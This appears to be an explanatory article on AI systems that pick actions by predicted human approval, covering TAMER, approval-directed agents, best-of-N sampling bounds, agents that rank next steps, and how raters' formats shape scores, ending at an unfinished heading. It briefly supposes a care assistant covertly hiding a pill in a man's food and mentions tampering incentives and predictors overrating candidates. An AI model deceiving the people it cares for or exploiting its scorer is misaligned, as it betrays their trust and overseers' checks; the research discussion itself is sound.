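# Choosing an AI's actions by predicted human approval

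## The method in outline and where it came from

An artificial intelligence system can choose its actions by predicting which ones people would approve of. People rate some possible actions, and a neural network learns from those ratings to predict how people would rate others. (A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights, which developers tune on examples instead of writing rules by hand.) At each decision, the system takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Nobody has to define a good action in advance. Any values the system has are those of the people who rated the actions, to the extent that the network has learned them.

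The method has two sources, about six years apart. One is research on letting ordinary people train game-playing programs by praise and blame. The other is an AI safety proposal for machines that act without pursuing goals.

### The loop

The method runs in four steps.

1. Generate: one part of the system, the generator, produces a handful of candidate actions for the present situation and describes each in a form that a person can judge.
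2. Rate: a person, the rater, gives some of the candidates a score or puts them in order.
3. Train: developers adjust the approval predictor, a neural network that takes in a situation and an action, until its output comes close to the ratings that raters gave.
4. Select: the system runs the approval predictor on every candidate and takes the one with the highest output.

In symbols, let s be the situation, meaning all the information the system has about its circumstances, and let a be a candidate action. C(s) is the set of candidates that the generator produces in s, and f(s, a) is the approval predictor's output, the rating it expects a to receive in s. The system then takes the action

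a* = argmax f(s, a), over all a in C(s)

where "argmax" picks out the action that has the highest score, as opposed to the score itself. This is the highest-approval rule.

The system selects an action at every decision, but raters judge only a small sample of the candidate actions. If people could rate every candidate, the predictor would be unnecessary. As the system meets new kinds of situations, raters judge a few of the new candidates and developers retrain the network.

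In an invented example, a home-care assistant looks after a man who lives alone and finds that he has skipped his evening dose of medicine. Its generator produces four candidate actions, and its approval predictor scores each one from 0 to 1.

| Candidate action a | Predicted rating f(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Remind him | 0.82 |
| Phone his daughter | 0.55 |
| Do nothing | 0.31 |
| Hide the pill in his food | 0.04 |

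The assistant reminds him. The scores for the four options generalise from ratings that people gave in other cases, since no rater has seen this one. The assistant has no rule against deceiving a client. It refrains from hiding the pill in his food only because that option has a low score, and the score is low because raters disliked similar actions.

### In what sense the score is a value

One can call f a value function, with some care. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the value of an action is a sum over the future:

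Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The approval predictor instead gives f(s, a), the expected rating of a single action, without summing future rewards. Future consequences affect that rating because the rater considers where the action is likely to lead before scoring it.

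In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) formalise this by writing δ(s, a) for a person's approval of action a in situation s. They require only that δ(s, a₁) exceed δ(s, a₂) whenever the person prefers a₁. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, is approval-optimal if it achieves the highest expected δ in every situation. Because the person has already weighed the long-term consequences, they set the discount factor γ to 0. This makes the system myopic, meaning that it optimises the score of the present action and ignores later scores. Knox and Stone (2009) had reasoned the same way in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They argued that a trainer directly judges what the program has just done, so the trainer's signal already determines a policy and summing future signals would waste computation.

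Summing can also do harm, as the medicine case shows. Suppose a reminder now would end the matter for the evening, but a reminder after an hour of doing nothing would earn 0.90 because it would be more pressing by then. With γ at 0.9, doing nothing first and reminding later comes to 0.31 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 1.12, against 0.82 for reminding at once. A system that added up approval would therefore delay the reminder to get a second rating. The highest-approval rule compares only 0.82 with 0.31, so it would remind the man at once.

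The drawback is that the rater has to supply all the foresight. In their theoretical results, Uesato and colleagues assume a user who knows the environment well enough that the action they most approve of at each step also leads to the best long-run result.

### Praise and blame: TAMER

Knox and Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, first presented their framework in *TAMER* (2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Earlier researchers had added human praise to ordinary reinforcement learning as one more reward. Knox and Stone instead had the program learn a model of the trainer's praise, written Ĥ(s, a), and use it to choose actions, so that it could keep acting after the trainer left.

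In their 2009 experiments, a person watched a program play and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. At each time step the program checked for a key press. If there was one, it compared the signal with Ĥ's prediction for the preceding action and adjusted the model's weights to reduce the error. If there was none, it left the weights unchanged, because the trainer might have looked away or might be content. In either case, it then scored the available actions and took the one with the highest score. The program did not deliberately explore. If a trainer kept punishing a bad move, its predicted score would eventually fall below that of another move, which the program would try next.

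The model did not have to reproduce the trainer's ratings exactly. It had only to put any two actions in the same order as the trainer would, because the choice depends on nothing else. (Halve all four scores in the medicine case and the assistant still gives the reminder.)

In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, programs trained by human approval learned quickly but levelled off far below the best self-taught programs. Nine people trained them, at least a quarter of whom could not program a computer. By the third game, the human-trained programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game, while the fastest of the self-taught programs listed for comparison cleared 5. The other self-taught programs had learned nothing by then, but after thousands of games two of them cleared more than 300,000 lines per game. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game,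 saying they did not think they could get the program to play any better.

In Tetris, a person has time to judge each placement. In Knox and Stone's other test, Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The program acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to respond to a particular action. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each key press evenly over the program's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. On average over a run, the 19 trainers' programs still collected more reward than the self-taught ones.

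TAMER had three of the four steps in the form given above. Its generator was trivial because the rules of the game supply the list of legal moves. Its predictor was a weighted sum of features, which Deep TAMER replaced with a deep neural network in 2018.

### Approval-directed agents

The second source is *Approval directed agents*, a December 2014 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called this behaviour approval-directed, and called the behaviour of a machine that works towards an outcome goal-directed. He argued that approval-directed behaviour would be safer when the designers make mistakes.

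Christiano described several ways to build Arthur, depending on the technology available. If a system could answer questions in ordinary language, one would ask it how Hugh would rate each action from 0 to 1 given a few hours to decide, then take the action with the highest rating. The hard case was a system that learns only from examples. It would predict Hugh's rating for each action, take the action with the highest prediction, and correct its predictions whenever Hugh chose to enter a rating. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high. A neural network trained on ratings comes closest to this version.

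A reader of Christiano's announcement, *Recent AI safety work*, described the practical scheme almost completely in a comment. Before making any real decisions, the system would invent scenarios and propose actions, many thousands of times, to people known for sound moral reasoning, and it would build a model of approval from their answers. Another reader asked how such a machine differed from a simulated copy of Hugh. Christiano replied that the machine predicts which actions the person would approve of, and that it need not simulate a person to do so. Because the predictions can be good or bad, he said, one can build a crude version immediately and improve it.

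Christiano also worked out how the rater should use the scale, which matters because f averages the ratings that an action might receive. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Christiano's remedy is to give a very bad rating to a crossing that ends in collapse and only a small penalty to needless caution. If Hugh gives 0 to the fatal crossing and 0.995 to an unnecessary detour, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but turning back now has one of about 0.995, so Arthur turns back. Christiano also advised Hugh to reserve high ratings for actions that were right given what Arthur knew at the time, and not to give them to gambles that happened to succeed.

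### Considered approval and the ratings people give

Hugh's ratings in the essay are mostly hypothetical, so he can take longer over each one than any real decision would allow, and he can have powerful computers, a staff of assistants and the benefit of hindsight. The target is considered approval, the rating a person would give after long thought with the relevant facts. But a neural network can learn only from the ratings people actually gave, perhaps in half a minute at the end of a shift.

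The forum post *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* draws a comparison from chess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, contains a network that immediately suggests a move. The program then searches through possible continuations and often chooses a different move. Both the first suggestion and the final choice concern the next move. Considered approval corresponds to the final choice.

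Write V(s, a) for considered approval and r(s, a) for the average rating that people in fact give. The predictor's total error then splits in two:

f − V = (f − r) + (r − V)

More ratings and better training shrink f − r but not r − V, which is the raters' own error. In the skipped-dose example, suppose now that the next dose is due in two hours and the leaflet tells patients to leave out a missed dose when the next one is that close. Raters who skim the case give "do nothing" 0.30 on average, but raters who had read the leaflet would give it 0.90. A predictor that outputs 0.31 is within 0.01 of the skimming raters' average and still wrong by 0.59.

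Christiano acknowledged the difficulty in a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*. Anyone who uses supervised learning, or training on labelled examples, has to actually carry out the reflection to produce the labels. Christiano thought this limited the reflection to something like a week of work by people with AI assistants, and he left open whether that would inform the rater well enough. In his view, the rater's task is at least bounded, because judging an action well enough to guide a system requires knowing only what the system knows. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, he proposed concentrating the effort on a small sample of actions. The system carries out 99 per cent of its actions without review. For the other 1 per cent, a second learner may challenge the proposed action. If it does, a human operator scores the action with as much automated help as the case needs.

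The problem remains. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) estimates that a capable machine would need billions or trillions of evaluations, far too many for people to do by hand. A "learned substitute" therefore has to rate plans in place of the human, and the post leaves unanswered what happens when its ratings differ from the human's own judgement.

### Neighbouring methods

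*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), describes three other ways of learning from people that are easy to confuse with this one. One is imitation learning, in which people perform the task and the system learns to do what they did. A home-care assistant trained this way would need records of carers dealing with skipped doses, and if some carers hid pills in food, it might do so too. Learning from approval requires less skill from people, because many who could not fly a helicopter can tell when someone else is flying it badly.

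Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations, but the system infers the demonstrators' goal and then plans its own way to achieve it. After watching carers, it might conclude that the goal is to get doses swallowed, and hiding the pill is an excellent way to do that.

The most similar method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which chatbot developers use widely. It has the same predictor, called a reward model, and raters supply the same kind of judgement. But developers use the predictor's scores to adjust a policy's weights until the policy tends to produce highly rated actions on its own, and they can then stop using the predictor. The highest-approval rule leaves the generator unchanged, and the predictor has to score the candidates at every decision.

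## Generating the candidate actions

The highest-approval rule can only pick from C(s), the set of candidates the generator produces. That set usually comes from a fixed menu, a list people wrote, or a language model.

A fixed menu of actions has almost no drawback in a game such as Tetris, where a program can score every legal placement. Outside games, designers have to write the menu themselves, and the system will never do anything they left off it. This restriction can be useful. For example, a home-care assistant that can only remind, phone or wait cannot hide a pill in someone's food, no matter how inaccurate its predictor is.

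People can also write candidate actions for particular kinds of situation. Experienced carers would think of options that a general menu lacks, and could word them so that a rater understood them. But someone has to write a new list for each kind of situation, and the list will lack any action its writers didn't think of.

Most recent systems sample from a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Given a description of the situation, the model writes an action, so it can propose something even in situations that nobody planned for. It picks each word partly at random, so running it again often gives a different action. Sampling takes extra computation, and the model may seldom or never produce some good actions. It will also produce some bad ones, which the predictor has to reject.

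Researchers call the method best-of-N when a system samples N candidate actions and chooses the one with the highest predicted approval. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a larger N makes a strong candidate more likely. But a larger N also makes it more likely that a candidate scores well only because the predictor is wrong.

### The best candidate sets the limit

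Suppose the home-care assistant could also have rung the pharmacist to ask whether it was too late to take the skipped dose, and the predictor would have scored this fifth option 0.93. The generator did not produce it, so the assistant still chooses to remind the man, which scored 0.82. A better predictor would not help, because it can score only the options the generator produces. If the next dose is due in two hours, the reminder may lead him to take a pill that he should skip according to the leaflet, a mistake the pharmacist would have caught.

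*Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) measured how often the right action was missing from the candidates on one task, finding a set of flights from Chicago to London. Its web agent sends a screenshot to a language model that can read images. The model proposes three actions, a small trained network scores them, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. With a fairly weak model proposing the actions, the agent consistently failed the task, while an agent using the stronger GPT-4.1 consistently succeeded. The paper used a successful GPT-4.1 run to define the right action at each step. That action was missing from the three candidates in 50.3 per cent of steps, present and chosen in 13.6 per cent, and present but not chosen in 36.2 per cent.

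They concluded that the generator was the main bottleneck, but the scorer was hardly better. When the right action was available, the scorer chose it about 27 per cent of the time, no better than picking one of three at random. The 50.3 per cent miss rate may be too high, because the answer key counts every other workable route as a miss.

A system can at least check whether all its candidates are poor. Otherwise it has to carry out the least bad one, which it may be unable to undo on a live website. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), a judge model rates its confidence in each candidate. If every rating is low, the system returns the candidates to the generator with the reasons for rejecting them, and the generator tries again.

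### How many samples it takes

Suppose the generator produces a certain good action with probability q each time. One sample misses it with probability 1 − q, and N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one sample contains it, called coverage, is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

| q | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
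| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |

For a 95 per cent chance of including an action that each sample produces with probability q, the number of samples N has to be about 3/q. An action that turns up once in a hundred samples therefore needs roughly 300.

The formula applies to one situation at a time, so using an average q can mislead. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on competitive programming problems. A single sample was right 21.1 per cent of the time, and a set of 128 samples included a right answer 54.1 per cent of the time. If q had been 0.211 for every problem, 128 samples would almost always have included a right answer, so q must have been close to zero for many of the problems.

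Coverage also limits what selection can achieve when the predictor makes mistakes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove several results about this. They compare the system with a target policy π*, which stands for the good behaviour one would like to match, and define a coverage coefficient

C = E[π*(a|s) / π₀(a|s)], averaged over actions a drawn from π*

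where π₀(a|s) is the probability that the generator produces a in situation s. If the target policy always takes one particular action, and the generator produces that action with probability q, then C is simply 1/q. An action with q = 0.01 has C = 100.

Let ε be the predictor's root-mean-square error on the generator's own samples. Huang and colleagues consider every method that works only from samples, their probabilities under the generator and their predicted scores. For any such method, and any C of at least 16 that the generator allows, there are cases where the method falls short of the target policy by at least

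¼ √C ε

With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall can be larger than ε because ε is an average over samples, and rare actions hardly affect it. If an action makes up 1 per cent of the samples, its squared error is weighted by only 1 per cent, so the predictor can be wrong about that action by 0.5 and still have an ε of 0.05.

For best-of-N, they prove an upper bound on the shortfall. Write C∞ for the largest value that the ratio π*/π₀ takes on any action. On a scale from 0 to 1, once N is at least C∞, the shortfall is at most a constant times

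exp(−N/C∞) + ε√N

When the target is a single action, the first term is exp(−qN), which for small q is almost exactly the chance that all N samples miss it. The second term grows with N, because more samples give the predictor more chances to overrate an action. With the best choice of N, best-of-N comes close to the limit that applies to every method, provided C∞ is not much larger than C.

Often it is much larger, and then best-of-N can do worse. Even when C is small, the shortfall of best-of-N can be of the order of ε^(2/3) whatever N is, which is about 0.046 for ε = 0.01. Huang and colleagues give a more cautious rule that accepts a candidate with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold. The rule's guarantee matches the general limit up to a constant factor and does not weaken as N grows. But the limit still depends on C, so this kind of rule cannot make up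 for a generator that rarely produces good actions.

### How large an action should be

Designers also have to decide how much counts as one action. When the assistant phones the daughter, its smallest actions are single key presses. A rater can't tell whether pressing 4 is a good idea, but can judge a message such as "Your father has not taken his evening pill; could you ring him?" An action could also be larger, such as a plan for the whole week with reminders, calls and a nurse's visit.

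Christiano encountered the problem of small actions in *Concrete approval-directed agents*. It seems much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to build one that can explain to an operator why a motor command was right. His proposal therefore depends on what he called explicability. A system must be nearly as good at explaining its actions as at choosing them, and its explanations must be rigorous enough for a person to tell right actions from wrong ones.

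Large actions are easier for a rater to understand but harder to generate. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, give the example of a model that makes 80 per cent of its decisions correctly. If a task takes ten steps and any mistake makes it fail, a sampled plan is entirely correct with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Eight sampled plans include at least one correct plan about 60 per cent of the time. If the system instead samples two candidates at each step and a perfect judge chooses between them, each step is correct with probability 0.96, and the whole task with probability 0.96^10, or about 0.66. This takes 20 sampled steps, compared with 80 for the eight plans. Sampling step by step also lets the system see the result of each step before it chooses the next.

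The judge can also change the size of the actions. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in which one language model proposed commands for a computer terminal and a stronger one chose among them. The stronger model tended to pick longer actions, which chained several commands together, and passed over those that only inspected a file. With four candidates per turn, the agents took about 40 per cent fewer turns. A person supervising such an agent would therefore have fewer chances to step in.

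### What the description leaves out

A rater judges a description of an action, so the wording can decide the rating. Almost anyone would rate "Serve him his dinner" highly, but "Serve him his dinner with the pill hidden in it" might describe the same action.

On the web, the description of a candidate action is usually something like "click button 214", together with the task and the current page. *WebOperator* (2025) describes an agent that scores such actions from 0 to 1 before taking any of them, based on how far each would advance a checklist for the task. The scorer can use only what the agent has observed, which may not include, for example, the website's database.

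One remedy is to add the likely result of the action to its description. Earlier systems did this by having a model predict the next page, either as a short summary or as the page's full structure. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) argues that the summary may omit the one change that matters, while the full structure buries that change among hundreds of unchanged elements. The paper instead trains a model to describe what distinguishes one result from another. A judge receives the description and two pages, one produced by the action and one produced by a different action from the same starting point. The model earns a reward if the judge picks the right page from the description alone. Scorers that used these descriptions ranked candidate actions better than scorers that saw only the actions, and web agents that used them completed more tasks.

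### Near-duplicates and variety

Out of 100 samples for the skipped dose, 70 might be reminders in slightly different words. The coverage formula already accounts for this, because a generator that mostly writes reminders has a small q for everything else. But each repeat uses computation and, if it reaches a rater, wastes their time. Developers can merge near-identical candidates before anyone rates them.

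The simplest way to get more varied candidates is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a language model choose less likely words more often. Zainullina and colleagues found that higher temperatures helped most when their coding agent drew only a few candidates. With many candidates, the temperature mattered little as long as it was not too low.

Another way is to ask the model for several different actions at once, as Biré and colleagues did. The extra actions can be worse than the model's first choice. When GPT-4.1 gave one action at a time, the agent completed 82.4 per cent of its tasks, but when GPT-4.1 listed three and the agent took one at random, it completed 72.1 per cent. When the scorer chose among the three, the agent completed 88.8 per cent. Longer lists brought no further gain in tests with the weaker model. When asked for more options, a model often padded the list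 with actions such as refreshing the page.

Training can reduce variety as well. Bagirov and colleagues trained their programming model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. The model's success rate with one sample rose from 21.1 to 25.7 per cent, but with 128 samples it fell from 54.1 to 51.6 per cent, making the model slightly less useful for generating many candidates. To counter this, they changed the training objective to reward the best of several samples instead of the average. That improved the best-of-several score by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods.

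### Agents that rank their next step

Several recent agents for coding and web tasks sample a few possible next steps, score them and carry out only the best. They score the steps first because they often cannot undo a step after trying it. Zainullina and colleagues explain that a command may change a machine irreversibly, and that even inside a software container it is hard to reliably save and restore the state.

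Their agent drew four candidates at each step. A separate language model, trained on records of earlier attempts, estimated how likely each candidate was to lead to a solution. On 50 real programming problems, the success rate rose from 22.8 to 32.4 per cent. Drawing more than eight candidates did not improve it further. Biré and colleagues' web agent drew three candidates, and the weaker model's success rate rose from 38.8 to 55.7 per cent. Both scorers learned from whether tasks succeeded, so these results support sampling and ranking as a method but do not test predicted approval.

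In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model to generate commands for a computer terminal, sampling eight at each step. A copy of the same model, trained as a scorer, compared the commands in pairs, and the agent ran the one with the best record. Kang and colleagues trained the scorer on 117,000 pairwise judgements from another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than from people.

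| How the agent chose its command | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| First sample, no ranking | 50.0% |
| Untrained copy of the generator, comparing pairs | 54.8% |
| Copy trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's preferences, comparing pairs | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol itself, choosing from the full list | 68.0% |

The generator was the same in every row, so it had been producing better commands than the ones the agent ran. The untrained copy was poor at finding them. When it had to choose from the full list, going from four candidates to eight raised success only from 49.3 to 51.0 per cent. On a harder set of terminal tasks, the trained copy did no better than the untrained one, though both beat taking the first sample.

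Bhandari and colleagues used judges with no special training. Their weaker generator scored 47.5 per cent with no ranking, 52.8 per cent with four candidates and 55.2 per cent with eight. The stronger one scored 73.3 per cent with no ranking, 77.9 per cent with four candidates and 76.7 per cent with eight. With ranking, the agents generated between 3.6 and 8.7 times as much text as without it.

Eight samples include an action with q = 0.01 only about 8 per cent of the time, so these agents mostly choose among steps that their generators already produce fairly often. The judge also has to predict what each step would do. Kang and colleagues had another model review the cases where their trained scorer disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol. About two-thirds of the cases that the reviewing model classified as clear mistakes by the scorer concerned what a command would do or whether it would run.

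## Collecting ratings and rankings from people

An approval predictor learns from people's judgements, so developers have to decide what to ask raters and what form the answers should take. Either choice can change which action gets the highest predicted rating, even if the raters' opinions stay the same.

### Four ways to record a judgement

A rater can answer yes or no, give a score, pick the better of two actions, or rank the whole list. One rater might judge the four actions for the skipped dose like this:

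| Format | The rater's answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Approves of reminding and phoning, but not of the other two | Which approved action is better |
| Score from 1 to 5 | Remind 5, phone 4, do nothing 2, hide the pill 1 | What this rater means by a 4 |
| Pairwise comparison | Reminding is better than phoning | By how much, and whether either is acceptable |
| Full ranking | Remind, phone, do nothing, hide the pill | The size of the gaps, and where the acceptable actions end |

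Yes-or-no answers from many people can distinguish between two actions that a single rater approves of. If 90 of 100 raters approve of the reminder and 70 approve of the call, the predictor learns to score the reminder higher. The score measures how many people approve, not how strongly they approve.

Comparisons don't require raters to share a scale, but they show only which action a rater prefers. A rater who must choose between hiding the pill and doubling tomorrow's dose will pick one, and the choice won't show that both are unacceptable. A system that sends poor candidate actions back to its generator therefore also needs some ratings.

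A full ranking yields many comparisons. As *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) points out, ranking k items implies k(k − 1)/2 pairwise results, so a ranking of four actions gives 6 and a ranking of ten gives 45. These results are not independent, because a rater who misreads one description may misplace that action relative to all the others.

Raters can also just pick the best of N options, and developers then pair the winner with one of the losers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, prove that a larger N makes each label more informative but gives developers poorer comparisons between middling options. If raters always pick the reminder, developers never learn whether phoning is better than doing nothing, which matters on an evening when the man has already ignored a reminder. Pukdee and colleagues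 recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating the options is the main expense.

### Sensitive scores and consistent scores

Christiano argued for asking raters to compare actions because scoring them individually is difficult. How good an action seems depends on what else the system could have done, and a rater who sees a single action may not know that. Scores also have to be sensitive and consistent, and these requirements conflict. If a slightly better action does not get a higher score, the scores give the system no basis for choosing it. But the finer the distinctions a rater tries to draw, the harder it is to draw them the same way every time.

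Suppose a tactful reminder deserves 0.02 more than a blunt one, and the rater's scores vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the rater scores the two reminders on different days, the blunt one will score higher about 44 per cent of the time. Rounding every score to the nearest 0.5 would make the rater more consistent, but the two reminders would then usually get the same score. A rater who sees them side by side can pick the tactful one.

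Even when raters never make mistakes, developers need far more coarse ratings than comparisons to put items in a fine-grained order. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows this for raters who each have their own unknown cut-off between one grade and the next. The result does not cover continuous scales, which can do better than comparisons according to some earlier work.

### Consistency and cost

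In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts both rate and compare the same items. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as composition. Two days after finishing, they began comparing the paintings in pairs, covering about half of the possible pairs in each category.

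The experts agreed more when they compared items than when they scored them. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. All five experts gave the same verdict on 42.4 per cent of the pairs, while verdicts derived from their scores were unanimous on 28.7 per cent of the same pairs. Differences in how the experts used the scale probably explain part of the gap. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. The experts were not fully consistent in their comparisons either, giving the same answer between 78 and 93 per cent of the time when a pair came up again.

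The comparisons took about 108 hours in total, and the scores took about 7. A single judgement took roughly as long in either format, but with 50 paintings there are far more pairs to compare than paintings to score. Comparisons gave more consistent rankings but took fifteen times the labour. The study does not show what the researchers would have achieved by spending the extra hours on scores from more people. The experts had also seen every painting before they began comparing, which may have helped them agree.

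Developers can save labour by combining the formats. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) proposes a method that can start with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to identify roughly which items are good, then use comparisons to rank those. Comparing items at random from the start wastes effort, because raters may spend time deciding which of the two worst items is worse. The method also uses each comparison to update its estimates of other items. If A has beaten B and C has beaten D, a win for B over C raises the estimate for A and lowers the one for D. In simulations, the method selected better items than the few existing methods for the task. It suits the highest-approval rule, which depends on the order of the best candidates and hardly at all on the order of the worst.

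### The wording of the question

The same rater can give different answers to "Do you approve?", "Is it right?" and "Which would you rather it did?" For example, a rater might believe that a man is entitled to skip his medicine and keep this from his daughter, but still worry about him.

| Question | Remind | Phone daughter | Do nothing | Hide the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
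| Is it right? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Which would you rather it did? | First | Second | Third | Fourth |

The reminder does well on every question. But if the man has already ignored a reminder, a predictor trained on "Is it right?" would favour doing nothing, while one trained on either of the other questions would favour phoning. The predictors would disagree even though the rater had made no mistake and had not changed their mind. If developers pooled the answers without recording which question each rater had answered, the data would contain contradictions that more careful rating could not remove.

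Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how easily presentation changes people's answers. Participants learned the rules of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They compared pairs of short paths. The vehicle might have earned more points so far on one path but driven better towards the destination on the other.

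Some participants also saw each path's points total, and others saw how far it fell short of the best possible play. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but both groups' preferences shifted towards the measure they were shown. Training people to judge by one standard or the other also shifted their preferences towards that standard within the same game. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was statistically significant only for some standards and versions of the game.

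### Rating an action that might go wrong

The format also matters when the rater knows something that the system does not. In the bridge case from *Approval directed agents*, Arthur sees a 1 per cent chance of collapse, while Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. The table shows the two ways of rating that Christiano compared, along with two other common formats. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

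| How Hugh rates | Safe crossing | Collapse | Needless detour | Necessary detour | Expected rating, crossing | Expected rating, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Fine scale | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.99 | about 0.995 |
| Five-point scale | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.99 | about 0.75 |
| Approve or disapprove | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

Arthur crosses in the first case and takes the detour in the second. In general, if a needless detour gets a rating of d, Arthur takes the detour when

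0.99d + 0.01 > 0.99

which means that d has to be above about 0.99. A five-point scale has no such value. The next score below the top is 4, or 0.75 after rescaling, so Arthur crosses. With yes-or-no approval Arthur takes the detour, but would also take it if the chance of collapse were one in a million, because Hugh never disapproves of a detour.

A comparison made with hindsight has the same effect as the first row. Hugh prefers crossing in 99 cases out of 100, and his answers do not show that the hundredth is a disaster. Christiano's other remedy, judging the action by what Arthur knew at the time, avoids this problem in any format. Hugh then chooses between a detour and a crossing with a 1 per cent risk of death, and one comparison is enough to record that he prefers the detour.

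### Disagreement between raters

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured disagreement between raters in two datasets for training chatbots. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and they disagreed about which was better in 39 per cent of pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and their scores implied opposite preferences in 24 per cent of pairs. Both figures exclude pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

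Carelessness did not cause most of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned each pair one or more causes. Answer length contributed to the disagreement in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or thought unimportant, contributed in 14 and 24 per cent respectively. Hiring more raters would reduce the effect of random mistakes, but it would not make people who like short answers agree with people who like long ones.

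Some answers may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets of ratings, they found that inconsistent raters also leaned in particular directions, so their errors would not cancel out in a large sample as random errors tend to. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

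### Standards that change during a session

A rater's standards can also change as the system improves. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used recordings of 50 people who each watched programs learn three video games and gave continuous feedback between −1 and 1 for five or ten minutes per game. Ji and Chen suspected that people reward any sensible attempt at first and later expect success. When they mapped one person's feedback, placing similar-looking clips close together, neighbouring clips often had very different scores.

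The plots fit that explanation, but they do not show when the person gave each score. The same pattern would appear if the person's attention lapsed, or if the clips differed in ways that mattered to the person but that the software that drew the map did not take into account.

The remedy works in either case. Ji and Chen compared only clips from the same five-second window, assuming that a rater's standard hardly changes in that time. Each window held ten clips, which gave 45 comparisons. They counted two clips as equal if their scores differed by less than 5 per cent of the range. Programs that continued learning from these comparisons did better than programs that learned from the raw scores, provided the person's feedback was good.

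COACH, a 2017 method by MacGlashan and colleagues, builds the changing standard into its definition of feedback. It treats a person's signal as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the program would normally do:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of the action and V(s) is the value of the program's usual behaviour in that situation. People praise an action if the program usually does worse, and criticise the same action if the program usually does better.

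A predictor that pools ratings from different times can therefore rank actions wrongly. Suppose reminding is worth 0.82, phoning 0.55 and doing nothing 0.31. Early on, the assistant usually does nothing, so when it phones the daughter, the rater scores the call 0.55 − 0.31 = 0.24. Later the assistant nearly always gives a reminder, and the rater, who now expects this, scores the reminder 0.82 − 0.82 = 0. If most ratings of phoning come from the early period and most ratings of reminding from the later one, the predictor will learn to score phoning above reminding. Comparing two actions at the same moment removes the problem, because V(s) is the same for both and cancels.

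### Kindness

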